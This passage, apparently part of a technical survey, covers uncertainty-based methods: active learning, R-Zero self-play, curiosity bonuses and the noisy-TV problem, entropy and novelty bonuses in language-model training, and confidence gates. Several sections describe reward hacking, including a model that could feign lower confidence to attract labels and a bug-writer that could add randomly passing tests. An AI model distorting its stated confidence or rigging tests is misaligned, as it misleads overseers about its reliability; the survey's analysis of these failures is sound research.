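
Entropy sampling pays for the coin's label, which tells the model nothing about the next coin. BALD pays for the bird's.

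### Questions that the model cannot learn

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared eight active learning methods with random selection in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. No method, including BALD, consistently beat random selection, and some did worse. The experiments used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. Seed sets ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added labels for another 10%.

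To find out why, the researchers trained a model on an entire dataset and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer over successive passes. For 25 to 30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. They inspected 100 such questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognizable groups, which the researchers call *collective outliers*. Some questions required reading a word in the picture or knowing what a symbol stood for. Others needed several steps of reasoning or were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. Active learning used its early labels on these outliers and moved to easier questions only as they ran out, whereas random selection chose every kind of question in proportion to how common it was.

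The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only partly captures this problem. The vague question about the shelf has no single right answer, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. A person can easily read the word on a car, so uncertainty about that word counts as epistemic. But more labels didn't help, because these models could not read text and the dataset did not teach them to. A selection rule would have to estimate whether a particular model will learn from a particular label, and none of the eight methods measures that directly.

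Karamcheti and colleagues then removed part of the pool, starting with the questions that had the lowest product of average confidence and variability, and repeated the comparison. With half the pool gone, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The advantage was smaller with 25% removed and smaller still with 10%. This is good evidence that the outliers hurt active learning, but the test didn't isolate their effect. Outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, so removing half of it must have removed many other questions too. The ranking also relied on the correct answers, so nobody could use it to clean a pool before labeling it.

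### Correcting a sample that is not random

Even if every selected example is learnable, the selected examples do not represent the pool. Training normally minimizes the average loss on the labelled examples because that average estimates the loss on all examples. Suppose a pool has 90 easy examples with a loss of 0.1 and 10 hard ones with a loss of 1, for an average of 0.19. If the program is nine times as likely to pick each hard example as each easy one, its first pick has a 50% chance of being hard and an expected loss of 0.55.

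Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving examples less weight the more likely the program was to pick them. For a single pick from N examples, the weight is 1/(Nq), where q is the probability of picking that example. Here it is 0.2 for a hard example and 1.8 for an easy one, which brings the expected loss back to 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the program picks M examples one after another without putting any back, pick number m gets the weight

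1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

Every weight is 1 if the selection is random or if the program labels the whole pool.

The correction removes the bias but does not always produce a better model. In linear regression, training with the weights improved predictions. In neural networks that classified images of digits and clothing, the weights made little difference or slightly worsened the results. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting, which makes a network's loss on its training examples look too low. Selecting hard examples makes the loss look too high, so the two biases partly cancel, and correcting only the selection bias leaves the effect of overfitting in place. They still recommend the weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting no longer interferes. The same reasoning supports using the weights when a developer checks calibration on labels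 that the model's own uncertainty selected.

### Confident errors that nobody checks

The correction works fully only if every example has some chance of selection. Many systems take the examples with the highest uncertainty scores, so an example that the model gets wrong with 99% confidence stays at the bottom of the list. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimated loss is then too low by the total loss on the excluded examples, divided by the size of the pool. If 50 of 1,000 examples are such errors, each with a logarithmic loss of at least 4.6, the estimate is too low by at least 0.23. Developers cannot detect this from the uncertainty scores, because an error and a right answer given with equal confidence have the same score.

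The danger is greatest with overconfident models. Tan and colleagues trained one model only for correctness, and it was as confident on hard problems as on easy ones, so its stated confidence would have been little help in finding its mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking some examples at random. If a developer buys 200 labels from the pool of 1,000 and chooses 20 of them at random, those 20 should include about one of the 50 confident errors. That label gets a weight between 8 and 10, so the estimate is right on average but varies a lot from one sample to the next. To find many confident errors, the developer has to buy more random labels or get the uncertainty estimate from a source other than the model being trained.

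### Choosing preference labels for language models

Developers often train language models on preferences, which are judgments by a person or another model about the better of two responses. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active with random selection of the pairs to label in online DPO, where the current version of the model writes the responses. The active method picks the prompts with the highest estimated entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in *implicit reward*, a measure of how much training has raised the probability of a response.

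They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions, using labels from AI judges. The judges did not consistently prefer the results of active selection, although each cycle of selection and updating took about 20 times as long. With the weakest judge, some models lost over 10 points on general benchmarks even though they won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions.

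Active selection did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from a drop in benchmark scores. When the model trained on harmlessness with randomly selected examples, its average score fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, the average hardly changed. The random-selection runs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 15 points, because only some of them collapsed.

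This test covered only one active method, and that method did not select on uncertainty alone. Picking pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward favors those on which the policy already has a strong preference. The entropy formula also adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length, so it favors prompts that lead to long responses. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects pairs by a different criterion, reports efficient learning across several models and datasets. The selection rule may explain the conflicting results, but a developer considering any such rule should first compare it with random selection.

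### When a model would gain from looking uncertain

In ordinary active learning, training minimizes the error on examples that already have labels, and the program computes the uncertainty scores afterwards. Training therefore doesn't reward high scores for bringing in useful labels. The failures described so far don't require such an incentive. They happened because the scores were a poor guide to what the model could learn, and because selecting by them made the training data unrepresentative.

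The model would have a reason to distort the estimate if rewards both shaped the score directly, as they can with stated confidence, and included the benefit of later labels. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions in a subject, and new labels would raise this to 80%, but the program buys labels only for subjects where the model states 50% confidence or less. Stating 50% instead of 60% adds 0.01 per question to the expected Brier penalty. If the reward covers only the current round, the model loses that 0.01 and gains nothing. If it also covers the next round, the model gains 0.2 right answers per question, twenty times the loss. The incentive would then exist, though the model might not discover it under a given training method.

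A developer can also reward uncertainty openly, by training one model to write questions that make another model uncertain.

### Paying a model to write questions that split the vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the *Challenger*, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the *Solver*, answers them. People supply neither problems nor answers. To score a problem, a program samples ten answers from the Solver and finds p̂, the share that match the most common answer. The Challenger's reward is

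1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|,

minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the batch. If all ten answers agree, the uncertainty part of the reward is 0. If seven agree, it is 0.6, and if five agree, it reaches its maximum of 1.

After a few updates, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps a problem if three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one, and uses the most common answer as the pseudo-label. The Solver then trains on the kept problems with a reward for matching the pseudo-labels, and the cycle starts again with the updated Solver.

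Very different questions can earn the Challenger the full reward, as the next table shows.

| Question | The Solver's ten answers | Reward | What the Solver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard but learnable counting problem | The right answer five times, five different wrong ones | 1 | Possibly a better method |
| "A right triangle has sides of 3 and 4. How long is the third side?" | 5 five times, √7 five times | 1 | To ignore one of two valid readings |
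| "Someone tosses a fair coin. Is it heads or tails?" | Heads five times, tails five times | 1 | To be certain about a coin toss |

The triangle question is ambiguous because the side of length 4 may or may not be the longest. All three questions also pass the filter. If the true probability of the leading answer is 50%, ten samples split evenly only about a quarter of the time, so the average reward is about 0.75 for all three questions. With human labels, an active learner that picked the coin question would waste one label. R-Zero does more harm, because it trains the Solver to be confident where no confidence is justified.

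Huang and colleagues justify the formula with a mathematical bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Solver and an ideal policy is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), which is largest when p̂ is one half. But the policy is ideal only in terms of the reward, which the Solver gets for matching a pseudo-label. A large value means that training could change the Solver a lot, and this is true for both the coin toss and the counting problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a similar objection for models that use tools to analyse images, which is that uncertainty measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a problem would improve its use of tools.

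A writer with more freedom could create uncertainty artificially. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a system in which a writer inserts bugs into software and a solver repairs them. The writer's expected reward is highest when about a fifth of the repairs succeed. If the writer can edit the tests, it can add one that passes at random a fifth of the time, whatever the solver does. A ban on random numbers would not prevent this, because the test could compute an equally unpredictable number from the text of the submitted code. In mathematics, a writer could lengthen the numbers in a multiplication problem until the solver failed often enough. These would be clear cases of reward hacking, but the paper presents them as theoretical strategies, not as behavior seen in training.

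### Falling label accuracy over the rounds

R-Zero improves scores at first, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. The uncertainty reward accounts for only part of this gain, since problems from an untrained Challenger already raised the score to 45.0%. Most of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain did not depend on the uncertainty reward, since its score rose from 48.6% to 52.1% with an untrained Challenger and to 53.7% with a trained one.

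The pseudo-labels became less accurate from round to round. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems were getting harder. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's problems right, but only 47% of the third round's. The following table comes from a separate check with Gemini as the judge and includes a variant in which a single model both writes and solves the problems.

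| Round | Two models: benchmark average | Two models: correct pseudo-labels | One model: benchmark average | One model: correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The two checks differ by 14 points in the third round, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. R-Zero's design makes a decline likely because the model itself labels the examples it is uncertain about, whereas in active learning a person labels them. The filter discards problems on which fewer than three answers agree, which are often badly posed, but it also discards those on which eight or more agree, where the pseudo-label is presumably most reliable. Even so, removing the filter lowered the average from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2%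 to 26.7% on general benchmarks.

*DARC* (2026) offers a further explanation, arguing that tying the difficulty of questions to the solver's current ability is unstable. In its toy model, a solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(τ − φ)). The question writer does best when τ equals φ, so its target moves whenever the solver's ability changes. In R-Zero, the program judges the Solver by the agreement among its answers, so a Solver that has only become more consistent appears more able. The Challenger is then rewarded for writing harder problems, on which the pseudo-labels are worse. Agreement can be badly misleading. In a majority-vote experiment in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it approached 100% while nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong.

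Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of its pseudo-labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were right. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong labels do limited harm as long as their errors point in unrelated directions. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces the variety of the model's outputs.

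In the two-model version, nothing rewards the Solver for being uncertain. The Challenger cannot change the Solver's parameters and can only search for questions that the Solver already answers inconsistently. The one-model version comes closer to rewarding a model for its own uncertainty, because an update that made its answers less consistent could raise its reward as a writer, although its reward as a solver discourages this. Its performance peaked after the first round and then declined. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, which is the opposite of feigned doubt, but they do not report whether the model's answers became more or less consistent. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model learned to distort its uncertainty.

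### Outside checks and rewards for improvement

Some later systems, including *Learning What to Practice* (2026), keep R-Zero's reward, and many of the fixes change the questions instead. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so it treats a problem about two pipes filling a tank and one about two painters sharing a wall as different, though both need the same equation. *R-Diverse* (2026) compares problems by the reasoning skills they exercise. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a guide model to keep the writer from drifting toward degenerate problems. It also changes the solver's training to preserve the variety of its answers, because the writer gets no reward when the solver gives the same answer on every attempt.

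In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) add human data to the training, using 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions. The Challenger sees up to five of these questions before it writes its own, and the Solver trains on both the human questions and the Challenger's. On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9% before training, 53.7% with R-Zero, 55.1% with 1% of the human data and 56.7% with 5%. A model trained on the whole collection averaged 56.0%. The uncertainty reward was the same as R-Zero's, so the improvement over R-Zero came from the human questions and the changes to the Solver's training.

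Other systems get the answer from outside the solver. *Search Self-play* (2025) keeps a question only if a model can answer it correctly from the documents the writer retrieved. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the writer proposes a program and an input, and running the program gives the correct output. A question asking how a fair coin will land would fail either check. A question can pass and still be useless for training, for instance if it requires an ability the solver cannot learn from such examples.

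*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for disagreement between three solvers: a 4-billion-parameter model at two sampling temperatures and a smaller model from another family. Each solver gives its most common answer, and the added reward is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if two agree and 1 if none do. After one round, the average score on three competition-mathematics benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than with R-Zero, but the score on the easier GSM8K was 0.6 points lower. The comparison is not quite even, because the new method also had an extra round of Challenger training. The reward resembles BALD but doesn't subtract each solver's own uncertainty. If each solver's most common answer to the coin question were random, exactly two of the three would agree three times out of four, and the question would receive 0.58 in those cases.

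In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) base the reward on measured improvement instead. In their system, SOAR, a teacher model writes practice problems for a student and is rewarded for the student's improvement on real problems so hard that none of 128 initial attempts had succeeded. The coin question should earn nothing under this rule, because practising it does not help with the real problems. Sundaram and colleagues report that this reward outperforms the internal rewards of earlier systems and avoids their instability and loss of variety. They also found that it mattered more for the practice problems to be clear and well structured than for their answers to be correct.

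Measuring improvement takes more computation than counting votes, since the program has to train a student to find out how much a set of problems helps. It also requires real problems with known answers, which R-Zero was designed to do without. A teacher could still raise its reward by preparing the student for those particular problems, so a developer would need a separate set to check whether the improvement is general.

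## Rewarding exploration where the model predicts badly

An agent that learns by trial and error has to come across a reward before it can learn how to get it. If the only reward lies at the far end of a maze, random moves may never reach it. Designers therefore often add a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward for going where the agent's predictions are poor, on the assumption that it has the most to learn there. Unlike active learning, a curiosity bonus rewards the agent for being uncertain, so the agent gains by finding or creating situations it predicts badly.

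### Three formulas for curiosity

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning system for its own prediction errors. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues recount in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021) that random environments soon caused problems for this approach, and that in another paper from the same year Schmidhuber rewarded the decrease in error instead. The table gives three later bonuses. In the formulas, s is what the agent observes, a is its action, s′ is the next observation, and e(s′) is a short numerical summary of s′, called its features.

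| Bonus | Formula | What the networks learn to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-prediction error | ‖f(s, a) − e(s′)‖² | The features of the next observation |
| Random network distillation | ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖² | The output of g, a fixed network with random parameters |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), … | The next observation, separately in each network |

At each step, the agent's total reward is the task reward plus β times the bonus, where the designer chooses the weight β. In random network distillation, the output of g is meaningless but always the same for the same observation, so the trained network ĝ copies it well for familiar observations and badly for new ones. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) warns that the bonus in random network distillation has no well-defined rate of decline, because it depends on how the network happens to learn.

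 The size of the bonus is therefore only a rough guide to how often the agent has seen something.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, rewarding them only for error in predicting the results of their actions. In up to three quarters of the 48 Atari games, the agents scored more points than random play. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the patterns of bricks grow more complicated as play continues, and losing restores the familiar full wall. Curiosity alone therefore taught the agent to stay alive. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put new sights along the route to success. In games where designers had not done this, the agent sometimes did worse than random play.

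### A screen that stays unpredictable

Suppose an agent earns a bonus equal to its squared prediction error, and can either visit a room or watch a screen that shows 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. The best prediction for the screen is 0.5, which earns the agent 0.25 on every flip, however long it watches. In the room, the squared error starts at 1 and halves with each visit, so the agent earns 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. From the fourth visit on, the agent would earn more by watching the screen, so an agent that maximizes this bonus ends up there.

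Burda and colleagues note that the error can stay high even if the coin is not truly random, because the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or information is hidden. The visual questions that Karamcheti and colleagues' models could not learn would also keep the error high.

Burda and colleagues built a test for this failure because it had not appeared in their games. The agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal, and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

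The agent in this test held the remote control, so its own actions produced the noise that kept its predictor wrong. Each wrong prediction raised its reward. This is the nearest parallel in curiosity research to a model that manipulates its own uncertainty estimate.

The agent can learn this behavior without any intent. Early in training, it presses the button by chance, and the new picture differs from the prediction, so the bonus is large. The update then makes the agent press the button more often. This is reward hacking without misreporting, because the predictor really is wrong.

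Mavor-Parker and colleagues found an unintended case in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and leaving a maze moves its banks to random places. An agent trained only on curiosity kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the banks' new positions or the explosions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose even as it explored less of the maze. Anyone using the score to measure exploration would have wrongly concluded that the curiosity bonus was working.

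### Features limited to what the agent controls

One fix is to predict only what the agent can influence. The designer trains a network to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. The features it learns, called *inverse dynamics features*, should capture what the agent controls and omit things like leaves moving in the wind or a television that changes channels by itself.

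Features trained to identify the agent's action do not filter out a television with a remote control, because the change of picture shows which button the agent pressed. Burda and colleagues tested these features and one other kind in a maze, and the television slowed learning with both. Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw the same weakness in Mario and Space Invaders after adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. These features can also filter out too much, since something the agent cannot immediately affect may still matter to its task.

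### Pictures that never repeat

Random network distillation and ensemble disagreement both stop rewarding the agent for watching the coin screen. ĝ's error soon falls because the screen shows only two pictures, and the ensemble's disagreement disappears because every network learns to predict 0.5. But ĝ's error can stay high on a screen that never shows the same picture twice. In the tests with random photographs, random network distillation also failed.

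*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) used a harder version, in which the agent carries the television through a maze and can watch fresh white noise at any time. Neither random network distillation nor ensemble disagreement beat an agent with no bonus. In theory, the ensemble's networks should all come to predict the same average picture, but this may take too long to be useful.

Their own method stores the differences between predictions and observations, and rewards the agent only for differences that a memory network cannot reconstruct. The network can learn to copy patternless noise from input to output, so the agent gets no reward for the noise. This agent's average return was about 0.9, compared with 0.85 without any bonus. The method therefore removed most of the harm in this environment but added only a small benefit.

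### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and the variance σ² of its own error. For each part of the observation, the bonus is

(error)² − ησ²,

where η is a weight. The training loss is (error)²/(2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ², in which the second term stops the network from claiming unlimited variance. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. On the coin screen, σ² therefore settles at 0.25, and with η = 1 the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

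The method worked well when the agent had the remote control. In small grid mazes, the television greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited, but hardly affected an agent using the method. With the random photographs in Mario and Space Invaders, the method beat forward prediction, inverse dynamics features and random network distillation. Without the photographs, inverse dynamics features and random network distillation did better than the method. In Bank Heist, subtracting the variance led the agent to explore more of the maze but score fewer points.

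The method also has a weakness that follows from the loss formula. The best σ² equals the average squared error whatever its cause, so the network can treat something difficult but learnable as noise. In effect, the bonus measures how far the actual error exceeds the network's predicted error, so new places earn a bonus only while that prediction is too low. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an explorer most needs them.

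### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's other proposal, to reward *learning progress*, avoids having to classify the error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revive it in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The bonus is

expected log error of the previous predictor − log error of the current predictor.

A second network estimates the first term from recently recorded errors, because the errors on single noisy observations vary. Hou and colleagues prove that the difference between two individual errors can be negative even when the predictor has learned something. With the expected error, and assuming independent Gaussian noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing. If an update halves the error in a room from 1 to 0.5, the bonus is ln 2, about 0.69. On the coin screen, both errors are 0.25, so the bonus is zero whether or not the agent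 holds a remote control.

Learning Progress Monitoring was tested in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall flickered with random noise, and in another an idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The competing methods did worst with the photographs, which the agent could trigger itself. Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 places with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better.

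The next table comes from a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. It divides the car's positions and speeds into 100 regions and gives the percentage that each method visited. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and produces random observations.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise control | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
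| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38% |
| Prediction error minus variance | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

Learning progress lost the least, but it started well behind two of the others. Its six-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because its results there had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points over five runs. The poor result for subtracting variance suggests this method's earlier success depended on the environment or the settings. In Atari games with the photograph trick, Hou and colleagues report the best results in four of six comparisons. Their score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders, where the method that did best without noise lost its entire score.

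Rewarding learning progress also has loopholes. Because the formula uses logarithms, reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.5, so an agent could keep refining predictions that are already good enough. If the predictor forgets old rooms, the agent could earn a bonus for relearning them. The agent could also keep earning bonuses for real progress by watching a screen that endlessly shows new facts that are learnable but useless.

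### Bonuses that cancel out around a loop

Potential-based shaping limits what an agent can gain from any bonus. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ, its *potential*, and pays

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation),

where γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, moving from a potential of 2 to one of 5 earns 3, and moving back costs 3. A loop earns nothing, so an agent cannot get rich by repeating it. Over a whole episode, all the intermediate terms cancel. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

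Curiosity depends on what the agent has already seen as well as where it is. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) therefore let Φ depend on the whole history of training. They prove that if Φ has an upper limit and never falls, the policy with the highest total reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because such a Φ must eventually almost stop rising, after which the bonus can barely favor one policy over another.

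They convert curiosity to this form by splitting it into two potentials. The first is the error of a fixed model on the current observation, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The second is the highest accuracy the learning predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. If that accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the agent earns 0.3 in total (again with γ = 1), and watching television earns nothing more. The designer can update the fixed model and the test cases between episodes, but not during one.

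Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. When Φ was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. They compared this with an ordinary bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Always pulling the right lever then earns 10 per step and no bonus. Pulling it every other time, and five different levers in between, earns an average of 5 per step plus a bonus of about 15 (with natural logarithms). With this bonus, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others, so it collected less of the real reward.

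The guarantee covers only the best policy at the end of training. It does not limit how much time the agent wastes before then, and it is trivial when there is no task reward, as in the games of Burda and colleagues, because every policy is then equally good. Endless novelty also remains a problem. Lidayan and colleagues describe an "infinite TV" with unlimited unique channels of useless information. If Φ counted channels, it would have no upper limit and the proof would not apply. A cap on Φ restores the guarantee, but the agent may still earn the whole bonus by watching channels. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in future task reward it makes possible, which would be zero for every channel. But a designer needs to know something about the task to estimate that value.

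### Entropy bonuses in language models

When a language model trains with an answer key, its entropy often falls quickly, and it may stop trying new approaches. A common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds β times the policy's entropy to the training objective, the opposite of the low-entropy rewards described earlier. The bonus encourages randomness in general without directing the model toward anything in particular.

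The bonus works badly in long answers. Suppose it moves 0.1% of the probability at each step to tokens that ruin the reasoning. A 512-token answer avoids all of them 60% of the time, but a 4,096-token answer does so less than 2% of the time. *TRE* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, a mild bonus helped when answers were short, but every bonus tested did harm when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. Even with a limit of 512 tokens, a strong bonus lowered performance by 64.1% in one setting.

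In the extreme case, an entropy bonus can reduce the model's output to pure noise. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows such a bonus driving a policy to a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. This is the clearest example of a language model that receives an exploration bonus without exploring anything useful. The model doesn't have to discover this behavior by trial and error, because the training objective directly favors randomness.

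A safe weight for an entropy bonus is hard to find in advance. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus. Entropy fell in the run trained only on mathematics and rose out of control in the run that also included programming. Instead of using the bonus, the developers relaxed the limit on how much one update can raise the probability of an unlikely token. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), models have performed well both with and without entropy bonuses, so the importance of these bonuses remains unclear.

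Newer versions limit the bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) computes entropy only over a reduced set of plausible tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to the advantage and treats it as a constant in the update, so training does not directly push entropy up. With this term, responses became longer but not more repetitive, and the model solved more problems when given many attempts.

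### Novelty bonuses in language models

Other bonuses reward a response for being unfamiliar. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies that add some form of exploration to training with an answer key. In mathematics, these methods have an advantage over curiosity in a maze because there is no random outside world to watch. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that the next state is simply the text so far plus the token just written. A model that can run code or search the web lacks this protection, since it could print random numbers.

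*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards a response for having a low average log-probability, the opposite of one of the confidence rewards discussed earlier. They warn that a model could earn this bonus with improbable, low-quality text, so they cap it at a fraction of the correctness reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is a third, a wrong answer can earn at most −0.67.

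They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the DAPO mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four tests was 48.2% without the bonus, 48.2% with a constant bonus, and 50.6% when they switched the bonus off later in training. One possible reason the constant bonus didn't help is that when all the sampled answers to a question are right, only the bonus distinguishes them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns small differences in wording into large advantages. A second version of the method, based on disagreement between several estimates of the expected reward, raised average accuracy from 46.5% to at most 48.6%.

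The first bonus also kept the model's confidence informative. When training rewarded only correctness, right answers at first had higher average log-probabilities than wrong ones, but this gap disappeared as training went on. With the bonus, the gap remained. Dai and colleagues explain that the bonus leaves confident wrong answers with less reward than uncertain wrong ones, so training suppresses the confident ones most.

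*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts random network distillation. Its method, IMAGINE, gives the bonus only to wrong answers and adds it after computing the advantages, so the bonus cannot turn a right answer's positive advantage negative. On puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 38.7% to 47.4%. On the 2024 AIME competition, the reported gain of 22% means 11 problems solved instead of 9.

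Response length is a recurring difficulty. Gao and colleagues first tried a bonus at every token and found that it severely degraded performance. The predictor trains on the opening of every response, but it has little long text to train on because only long responses contain it, so it continues to score long text as novel. They now score each response as a whole. Responses still became longer than in ordinary training, which they attribute to more complex reasoning. The rise in accuracy supports this, but wrong answers also tend to be longer and only wrong answers receive the bonus, so the reward may account for some of the length.

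Zhang, Li and colleagues reduce the same bias with a different formula. They estimate how often the model has visited a state by training a second network to predict random coin flips. Each visit comes with a new flip, coded +1 or −1, and the network learns the average. After n visits the average has an expected square of 1/n, so a larger squared output indicates a rarer state. They add up these values over the response and take the square root of the total. If every token contributes 1, the bonus for a response of 400 tokens is 20 instead of 400, and quadrupling the length only doubles the bonus. They also exclude isolated high-scoring tokens and any program code in answers to mathematics problems, because the code would increase the bonus without helping to solve the problems. They report better results on mathematics and database queries.

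A novelty bonus does not always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model that searches for documents and gave it a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training with the correctness reward alone expanded the range of problems the model could solve more than training with the bonus did. The comparison is imperfect because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, but the model's searches were already varied before training, so the bonus had little to add.

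In nearly all these experiments, an answer key limits what a model can gain from novelty alone. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open how to encourage exploration without an answer key while preventing reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries this with a bonus, weighted at 0.1, for responses whose internal representations in the model differ most from those of other responses to the same prompt. An unusual response may be no better than the others, so the method depends on its main reward, which comes from comparing responses in pairs, to favor variety that is useful.

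## Letting confidence decide how much computation a question gets

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for its uncertainty. In a finished product, uncertainty more often costs money, because the program uses extra computation on questions the model seems unsure about. The program picks those questions with a *confidence gate*, a rule that chooses how to handle each case by comparing the model's confidence to a threshold. Four designs for these gates are common.

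| Design | Signal | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Entropy or top probability of a classifier partway through a network | Skip the remaining layers if confidence is high |
| Cascade | A cheap model's token probabilities or stated confidence, or a separate classifier's score | Call a costly model if confidence is low |
| Stopping a chain of reasoning | Confidence in recent tokens or in an interim answer | Answer if confidence is high, or abandon the attempt if it is low |
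| Sampling during training | Success or agreement among the first few answers | Draw more samples if the result is still uncertain |

Only the last design is normally part of training.

### The cost of a distorted gate

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. A first pass uses 1 unit of computation per question and a second pass uses 10. The first pass gets 300 questions wrong, and the second would get all of those right. The gate sends questions to the second pass in order of confidence, lowest first, and the 300 wrong answers have the lowest confidence.

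| Confidence | Questions sent on | Total cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 300 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Too low | 800 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Too high | 50 | 1,500 | 250 |

Inflated doubt more than doubles the computation without correcting any more errors. If the gate sent on more than 900 questions, skipping the first pass would take less computation. Overconfidence is harder to notice because it looks like a saving in computation until somebody checks the answers.

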